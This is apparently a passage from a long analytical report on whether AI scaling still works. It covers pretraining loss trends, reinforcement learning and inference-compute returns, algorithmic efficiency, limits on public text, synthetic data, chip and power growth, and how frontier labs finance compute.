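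The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed part of this. It said that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and the model had improved as expected with scale, but that Anthropic was using it to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* explains why this could make commercial sense. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so if it could pass most of the larger model's ability on to the smaller one, it had little reason to sell the larger one. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a model can meet its loss forecast and still not be good enough to justify five times the price.

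OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users were disappointed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, though OpenAI did not say so. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

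If GPT-5 had continued that trend, it would have needed about 10²⁷ operations. By You's estimate, this would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving customers. Training models to reason offered similar gains for much less money. The pause therefore shows that very large pretraining runs were a poor buy in 2025, not that they had stopped lowering loss. xAI's experience is stronger evidence for the doubters. Transformer says Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspected that xAI had spent heavily on scale while its competitors had better training methods.

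Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, gave a more optimistic account when the company released Gemini 3 in November 2025. He wrote that the improvement in pretraining since Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, and that no limit was in sight. Vinyals had seen the results, but he also worked for the company launching the product. He did not say how much of the gain came from making the run larger rather than from other improvements.

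OpenAI's loss chart gives the longest public record of pretraining at a leading company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Loss then fell from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge drop by GPT-6.2 and a further drop for a model OpenAI had not released. On this reading, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training, and pretraining became important again in 2026.

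Toby Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to guess, so loss per token could stay level while models improved. That might explain part of the flat stretch, but probably not the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but notes that the sample of code is small.

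Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same code and with the same tokens, close to the loss of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model. Such direct comparisons between companies are rare. Anthropic had not published an equivalent figure by early December. Mowshowitz points out that the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legally required quiet period until 14 December.

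Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the 2026 improvement came from larger runs. The company attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. That explanation combines the effects of better methods and more chips, but a buyer deciding whether to pay for a bigger run needs to know each effect separately.

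The link between lower loss and greater ability is also uncertain. Pachocki says that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doubts that it shows lower loss caused the leap, because so much else was improving at the same time. Models also became far better at mathematics and programming between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while loss on the chart hardly moved, which supports his doubt. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

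### Hooker's small models

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She had already questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which examines laws that single out models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, gives examples of small models outperforming much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker found a systematic trend of this kind in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

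Training compute depends on both parameters and training tokens. The table below uses the developers' published token counts, the 6ND rule, and the refitted Chinchilla formula.

| | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 180 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1,900 | about 19 |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
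| Loss predicted by the formula | 2.02 | 1.93 |

Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama but took only about five times as much compute to train. Llama took more compute than Chinchilla, even though it had about a ninth of the parameters.

The comparison still supports part of Hooker's case. The formula predicts that Falcon would have had the lower loss if both models had learned from the same text by the same methods. Llama still outperformed it, so better text, better later training or other improvements more than made up for a fivefold disadvantage in compute. A government that regulated models by compute alone would have wrongly ranked Falcon above Llama.

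Meta also trained a larger Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, on the same 15 trillion tokens, using nearly nine times as much compute as for the smaller model. In Meta's own tests, the larger model's chat version scored about 82% on MMLU, and the smaller model's scored about 68%. With nearly the same text and methods, the larger run produced a clearly more capable model, though a customer with simple needs might still have preferred the cheaper one.

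BLOOM is a weak baseline for a different reason. It was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of what Chinchilla's developers recommended, so its size overstates how capable it should have been.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader check, using about 7,000 results to estimate the score that the best models reach at each level of pretraining compute. If Hooker is right that the relationship between compute and performance is changing quickly, these scores should rise quickly over time for the same compute, but they were mostly stable except in mathematics. This is evidence against her claim for most kinds of task, although it applies only to models near the top for their compute, and an average developer may have gained more from better methods. The finding also helps explain why small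 models on the leaderboard have come to rival older large ones, which is partly because developers now train them on far more text, and that uses more compute.

### Sutskever and LeCun

In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Now that models are so large, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs."

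The main argument for this view is that people learn from far less experience than machines do. A writer for the publication Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. LeCun wants to replace next-token prediction with systems that learn how the world works by predicting events in a more abstract form, ignoring details that don't matter. A robot using one such system, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. So far this works only for fairly short, specific tasks, and nobody has shown that the approach can match language models at mathematics or programming.

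Both men's arguments can hold even if loss keeps falling, so good loss forecasts do not refute them. Sutskever's claim is about where the next big gains will come from. The large fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining was finished, but OpenAI credits research as well as compute, which is close to what he predicted. He would be wrong if companies got most of their gains by scaling up the same methods, but the public record does not suggest that they did.

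LeCun's claim applies only to scaling by itself, which no leading company relies on. The mathematical results of 2026 came from language models that had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so they don't contradict his claim, but they are evidence against the broader view that language models are a dead end. His strongest point is about how much experience a model needs to learn something new. If larger models needed steadily fewer examples to learn unfamiliar skills, scaling would be closing the gap he cares about, but we can't tell from a lower average loss whether that is happening.

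## How much progress comes from other sources than larger pretraining

Companies can improve a model without larger pretraining by giving it more reinforcement learning, letting it reason for longer before it answers, or finding better algorithms and training data. Between January and October 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25%. Bengio and colleagues count this among the gains that came largely without larger training runs. Each method has its own curve of returns, and longer reasoning uses extra compute for every answer.

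### How predictable RL is

Pretraining studies predict loss, while RL studies usually predict the share of problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted a curve that flattens, and found it more stable than a power law. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), mostly on mathematics problems whose answers software can check. The curve is:

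R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R(C) is the share of unseen problems the model solves after RL with compute C.
- R₀ is the share it solved at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the score approaches.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the score climbs.

B was about 2 for the best recipe, which means the model reaches 99% of the possible gain at ten times M, and another tenfold increase adds less than 1%. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, by contrast, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. RL on a fixed set of problems can therefore approach its limit much sooner than pretraining does.

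Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then let the run continue to 100,000. The later scores fell close to the prediction. A larger mixture-of-experts model also followed its curve, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These forecasts are useful, but they extend to only two or three times the compute used to fit them, compared with 300 times for Marin's Delphi forecast. They also predict only the rest of a run already under way, on problems from the same collection as the training set.

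The ceiling on RL performance depends on both the training method and the model. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%, and some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at larger ones. The larger model beat the smaller one's score with a sixth of the RL compute, so spending more on pretraining can make later RL more productive.

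Meta has reported a different pattern for its Muse Spark model, with training scores rising in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two shapes by training a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitting both curves, and then continuing to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the straight line did better for a model trained on mathematics alone, but it predicted too much improvement for a model also trained on coding. Forecasts for mathematics tests held up well, while those for coding and planning were less reliable. The early part of a run may therefore not show where the curve will bend, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to buy ten times more RL.

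The longest successful extrapolation comes from games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. They gave the agents chess-style ratings based on which of two agents scored higher on the same level. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 rating points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual chess scale, a gap that size means the agent with more compute would win almost four times in five. The trend held at 100 times the compute of the smaller experiments, although raw game scores did not extrapolate well. The agents were small networks not trained on language. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every reinforcement learning environment has a scaling law, because the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute.

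Besides more chips, scaling up RL also requires developers to collect high-quality tasks and run experiments first, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. The experiments take longer on large new models. These requirements help explain why OpenAI did not simply give GPT-4.5 much more RL.

### Longer reasoning and who pays for it

When a model can reason at greater length, its score usually rises by a similar number of points each time the number of tokens doubles. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, finds that 100 times as much inference compute often raises a model's score on reasoning tests from about 20% to about 80%, or roughly 30 points for each tenfold increase and nine for each doubling. All scores must level off near 100%, and some do so earlier.

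A straight line of this kind is weak evidence of good reasoning. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord warns that brute force can produce a similar chart. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can recognise a correct answer, then 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of success without its reasoning any better.

Longer reasoning also adds to the cost of every answer, whereas training is paid for once. Suppose a company sells 10 billion answers that cost it one cent each. Spending another $100 million on training would add one cent per answer, and less if it sold more. Making each answer 30 times as long would add 29 cents per answer, or $2.9 billion in total, and that total would grow with sales. However, customers can choose to use longer reasoning only for questions that justify the cost.

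### Ord's division of the gain

RL and longer reasoning are usually introduced together, because RL teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate their effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point.

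On the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, the reasoning model's full advantage was 34 percentage points. Ord divided it as follows:

1. He drew the line relating the reasoning model's score to the number of tokens it used.
2. He read off the line at the number of tokens the older model used. The reasoning model would have scored 6 points more than the older model at that length, so he credited these 6 points to RL.
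3. He followed the line up to about 30 times as many tokens, which added another 28 points. He credited these to inference compute.

Inference therefore accounts for 28 of the 34 points, or 82%. The line rises by about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the 6 points from RL are about what the model would gain by writing twice as many tokens. Ord repeated the analysis on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition.

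| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested a split of about half and half, based on testing the reasoning model with its hidden reasoning turned off. They noted that it still wrote about twice as much as the older model. On the MATH line, doubling the output length adds nearly 6 points by itself, so this difference matters a good deal.

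Ord's split is a sound way to divide the running costs but a poor way to assign credit, because the 28 points depended on both RL and the extra tokens. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without RL, and most of RL's benefit would have been lost if the token count had not grown. The evidence also comes from one pair of models, and if Sonnet 3.7 had a better base model than Ord assumed, RL's own share would be even smaller.

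His second argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, concerns the gains from further RL. OpenAI's launch charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showed AIME scores rising with both RL and inference compute. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

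Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started so small. In Ord's illustration, if RL grows tenfold from 1% of the pretraining compute to 10%, the total rises by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI's launch chart suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord's educated guess is that RL would have to grow a million times to match a jump between early GPT generations, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. He concluded that the period when RL could be scaled up with little added compute was almost over, and that further gains from compute would have to come mainly from longer reasoning.

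Ord connects this poor scaling to how little a model learns from RL, which provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. But a constant disadvantage would delay the gains without changing the slope of the line. The slope would be shallower only if the disadvantage grew during training, which could happen if answers got longer. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of steps, this would halve the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Developers might avoid some of this loss by limiting the length of answers.

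### Nesov, Epoch AI and Greenblatt reply

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, disputes the premise that pretraining had stalled. In the discussion of his post *Slowdown After 2028*, he argues that returns to pretraining were always roughly logarithmic, so each similar gain required several times as much compute and data. People who share his view add that GPT-4.5 had perhaps ten times the compute of GPT-4, not the usual hundred, so the old trend predicted a smaller improvement. On this account, larger pretraining runs had to wait for new data centres, and RL's rapid growth was a one-time boost as its compute caught up with pretraining.

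Ord questions the practical value of scaling, not the scaling law itself. He lists the high cost of running very large models as one reason pretraining stalled. If larger runs caused much of the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026, that fall fits Nesov's account better than it fits a lasting stall.

Nesov is not optimistic about RL either, because he sees signs that current reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. If RL only makes a model choose its good ideas more often, the model should do better on the first attempt without solving more problems overall. This was roughly the usual result in mathematics, where the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts often fell. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, first-attempt success rose from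 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

They also looked at how one model solved 240 questions. After RL, it used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that the base model had not used on that question. The base model had only 16 attempts at each question, so a rare strategy could easily have failed to appear. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies could explain both wider and narrower coverage. Their results do not settle whether much longer RL runs create new abilities.

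Epoch AI objects that inference gets cheaper quickly. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five to ten times a year, as models need fewer tokens and each step becomes cheaper. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If prices keep falling at the estimated rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years.

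Falling prices help people who can wait, but someone who wants the newest ability on the day it appears still pays full price. Some of the fall may also be overstated, because small models that copy larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Epoch AI also considers Ord's figure of 10,000 too uncertain to rely on. The o1 charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and the slope may have improved since. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common alternative, though at much smaller budgets than OpenAI's.

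A third reply is that using more compute on the same task differs from using more because the task is larger. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt recommends comparing an AI's cost with that of a person doing the same task. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and an AI does a one-hour task for $5. If a newer model does a ten-hour task for $50, it uses ten times as much compute but still costs 5% as much as the person. If the newer model costs $50 for the one-hour task, that is 50% of the person's cost, and further increases like this would make the AI more expensive than the person. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 resembled the ten-hour case, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they cannot confirm it.

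Greenblatt's distinction is a good answer to worries about the rising cost of ever longer software projects. It is a weaker objection to Ord's analysis of Sonnet 3.7, because the questions in that analysis stayed the same while the number of tokens rose up to thirtyfold.

### Better algorithms and data

Better algorithms and data can improve a model without more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. It puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a 10- to 30-fold yearly increase in the effective compute of the leading training runs. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency gains would account for 30% to 53% of that growth.

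The range is wide because nobody observes efficiency directly. Researchers have to compare either the compute used by models of similar ability from different years or the ability of models with similar compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries both. With compute held fixed, it estimates yearly progress at 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own ability scale, with a median of about 0.4. Such comparisons also combine the effects of better model designs and better training text. Patel and Han found that better text contributed more in public pretraining methods.

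A more basic problem, which Davidson raised, is that some improvements bring their full benefit only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) combines experiments with earlier estimates to compare newer methods with LSTMs, the networks that language researchers commonly used before transformers. The advantage of the newer methods depends strongly on compute. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore come from a few old ones whose benefits grow as compute budgets rise.

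An earlier study by Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved 2.83-fold a year, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute of notable models. At one extreme, if growing scale caused all of the efficiency gains, ten times the compute would raise efficiency about 5.5-fold, and the gains would stop when compute stopped growing. If scale caused none of them, they could continue at 2.83-fold a year on the same chips. The paper's evidence suggests that scale plays a large role, whereas Davidson expected a small one, but that evidence relies on extrapolation from smaller experiments.

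The finding also means that developers of small models have probably gained less from new training methods than the headline rates suggest. They may still benefit from better text and from training their models on examples that large models generate.

### What "scaling works" now covers

Until about 2024, "scaling works" usually meant that larger pretraining runs produced better models. The phrase now also covers more RL and more inference, and evidence for one kind of spending is often poor evidence for another. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that a great deal of inference compute can be worth buying for an important enough problem, but a company can't use it to decide whether to make its next pretraining run ten times larger.

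The returns on each kind of spending also depend on the others. A better base model makes RL more productive, and RL makes long reasoning useful, so progress can't be divided into fixed shares. The best use of a company's next dollar also changes over time. In 2025 it was often RL, because a tenfold increase added little to the total bill. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was waiting for reasoning "to catch up to log-linear returns", and Transformer reported Epoch AI's view that RL and other later training could not keep growing at that pace for much more than a year. A slowdown in one kind of spending may only mean that another now offers better returns.

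Laws have been slower to adjust and still rely partly on training compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes how the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and how California's AI safety law uses thresholds for both compute and revenue. Training compute was a reasonable guide to ability when most gains came from pretraining, but it is a weaker one when a customer can raise the same model's score on a hard test from 20% to 80% by paying for 100 times as much reasoning.

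## Whether data, chips and money allow further scaling

A company can achieve the returns that a scaling law predicts only if it can obtain enough text, chips and money. Under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, a training run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text, so further scaling requires more text as well as more chips.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much useful text people have put on the public web. They started from Google's index, which holds about 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At roughly four bytes per token, and after allowing for uncertainty in each figure, this came to about 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that only 10 to 40% of this text was good enough to train on, and that training on the good part repeatedly could be equivalent to having up to five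 times as much of it. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The same rule shows how large a run would use it all up. If N = D/20, then C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, and so:

D = √(20C/6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues expected a run of that size in about 2028, and gave an 80% chance that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. If developers trained smaller models on more text to save on running costs, the date would be earlier: 2027 with five times the usual tokens per parameter.

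The forecast is hard to check at the end of 2026 because the leading companies keep the size of their datasets secret. Marin's largest run used 18 trillion tokens, about 6% of the effective stock. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though some other estimates are lower. The formula gives about 41 trillion tokens for that much compute. Neither figure suggests that anyone has used the whole stock, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reports that leading developers are starting to reuse text as new web text runs out. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, it reaches 5 × 10²⁸ operations in mid-2028, so the central date still looks reasonable.

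In 2022 the same team expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They revised this forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, and that models could learn from the same text several times.

Other sources of human text would help less than their size suggests. Private messages and closed social networks could raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay running out of data by only a year and a half. Using this private text would also violate people's privacy, and rival companies hold different parts of it. Paying people to write is possible, but ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

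A company could also train a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to about 100 times more compute before they level off. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a similar estimate. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the model's limited size accounts for about 51% of the reducible loss, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same data could remove only that part. Increasing model size and data together would take about 56 times the compute to achieve the same reduction.

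### Reusing the same text

The Chinchilla formula treats a trillion new tokens and 100 billion tokens read ten times as the same thing. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed replacing D with an effective amount of text, D′:

D′ = U × [1 + R(1 − e^(−r/R))]

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of extra passes through them, and R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The first few repeats are nearly as good as new text, but the effective amount cannot exceed (1 + R) times U. Villalobos and colleagues put this ceiling at 3 to 15 times U. If the ceiling is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text and forty passes are worth about 14 times. If the ceiling is 3, four passes are worth 2.6 times and further passes add very little. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repetition, so applying these multipliers to it would count that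 benefit twice.

Bryant and Liu add the risk that a large model will memorise a small dataset and do worse on new text. Their formula is:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

- D now counts only unique tokens, and T counts every token the model sees, including repeats.
- L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is the natural logarithm of 32,000, or about 10.37.
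- The three terms in h are the penalties for a model that is too small, for too little training, and for memorising. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results.

More passes through the text shrink the second term but don't change the third, which grows with model size. If this is right, any fixed dataset has a best model size, beyond which a bigger model would do worse even with unlimited compute.

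Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on runs they had kept out of the fitting, and theirs had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was a forecast for language models trained repeatedly on simple stories, which is close to the case that matters here.

Better training methods can also lower the loss a model reaches on a fixed amount of text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied training with plenty of compute but limited text. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, helped a lot. Together with tuning other settings, it cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 on 100 million unique tokens. They then trained models on both the original text and a copy with random tokens hidden, which lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter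 model from 3.347 to 3.317 but required more compute per step.

Xu and colleagues estimate that hiding tokens helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year when Villalobos and colleagues made their forecast, and at that rate the gain would cover less than four months of growth. The estimate comes from experiments with 200 million to 400 million tokens, at least 45,000 times fewer than Marin used, so the effect could be larger or smaller at Marin's scale. Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts larger models more, which is a bad sign for the biggest runs. The Chinchilla formula does not account for this effect.

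### Training on text written by AI

AI can easily produce enough text for training, but it is hard to produce text that teaches a model something new. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36.5 trillion a year.

Training models on their own output works best when software can check the answers. A model can write millions of mathematics solutions or programs, and developers can keep only the ones that pass the check. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. Without such a check, models that learn repeatedly from their own output tend to produce more uniform and less realistic text. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which adding human text reduced this problem.

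Many valuable skills can't be checked quickly. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning, says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Tasks that teach a model to resist attacks need these experts in attacking models. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, considers a more extreme plan in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and narrates the job. He thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin, and that the first attempt to train on them would fail.

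Tom Davidson expects AI to overcome this by finding ways to learn from far less data, since people already do. That is a good argument that such methods exist, but it doesn't help much in predicting when anyone will find them. Meanwhile, companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use around 20% of their compute to generate synthetic data. For now, synthetic data is a good reason to expect continued gains in mathematics and programming, and a weaker one for work such as running a company.

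### Chips and power

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November. Because this is an average over several years, it could hide a recent slowdown. Epoch AI has little information about closed models after early 2025, and Ord thinks pretraining compute in particular now grows less than threefold a year.

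The largest known AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that its chips and other computing equipment draw 1,246 megawatts and have the computing capacity of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieved a third of that, Colossus 2 could complete about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, roughly eight times the estimate for Grok 4. Meta's Hyperion site should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. In nine months it could complete about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, more than half the number needed to use up the public text. Chips and text could therefore become limits at about the same time.

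Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these rates imply 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold trend. But Epoch AI expects run length to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, because a company that trained for longer could lose to one that started later with better chips and methods. Growth would then fall to a little over threefold a year, unless developers spread runs over several sites or used their chips more efficiently.

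Power use is growing more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the highest power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the largest sites of 2028 must already be under way.

The world's supply of chips is a tighter limit in the long run. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Google chips shipped by the company's supplier, Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

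Leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the world supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing at OpenAI's pace, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world supply.

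Keeping up fourfold annual growth would then require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, because the performance per dollar of AI chips improves only about 1.49-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion dollars of spending in 2027 would become more than seven trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

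### Who pays

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, according to *The price of the frontier*, in which Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. At that rate, costs have roughly doubled each year, well below the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports. Either growth has slowed, or outsiders can no longer estimate the cost of the most expensive runs. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

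Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company could therefore do a much larger run by moving chips away from experiments, but it would learn less about how to train the next model.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud and internet companies would make $770 billion in capital investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI also expected this spending to overtake the companies' cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would make them more dependent on savings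 and borrowing.

OpenAI depends on outside money too. Early in 2026 it expected to burn $25 billion in cash that year and $57 billion in 2027, and didn't expect positive cash flow until 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. It forecast nearly $440 billion in training costs.

In August, lenders seemed willing to fund this kind of growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips, and Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part but wanted 8.5% on the part without a guarantee, which would also be repaid last. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely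 to be the immediate limit on growth.

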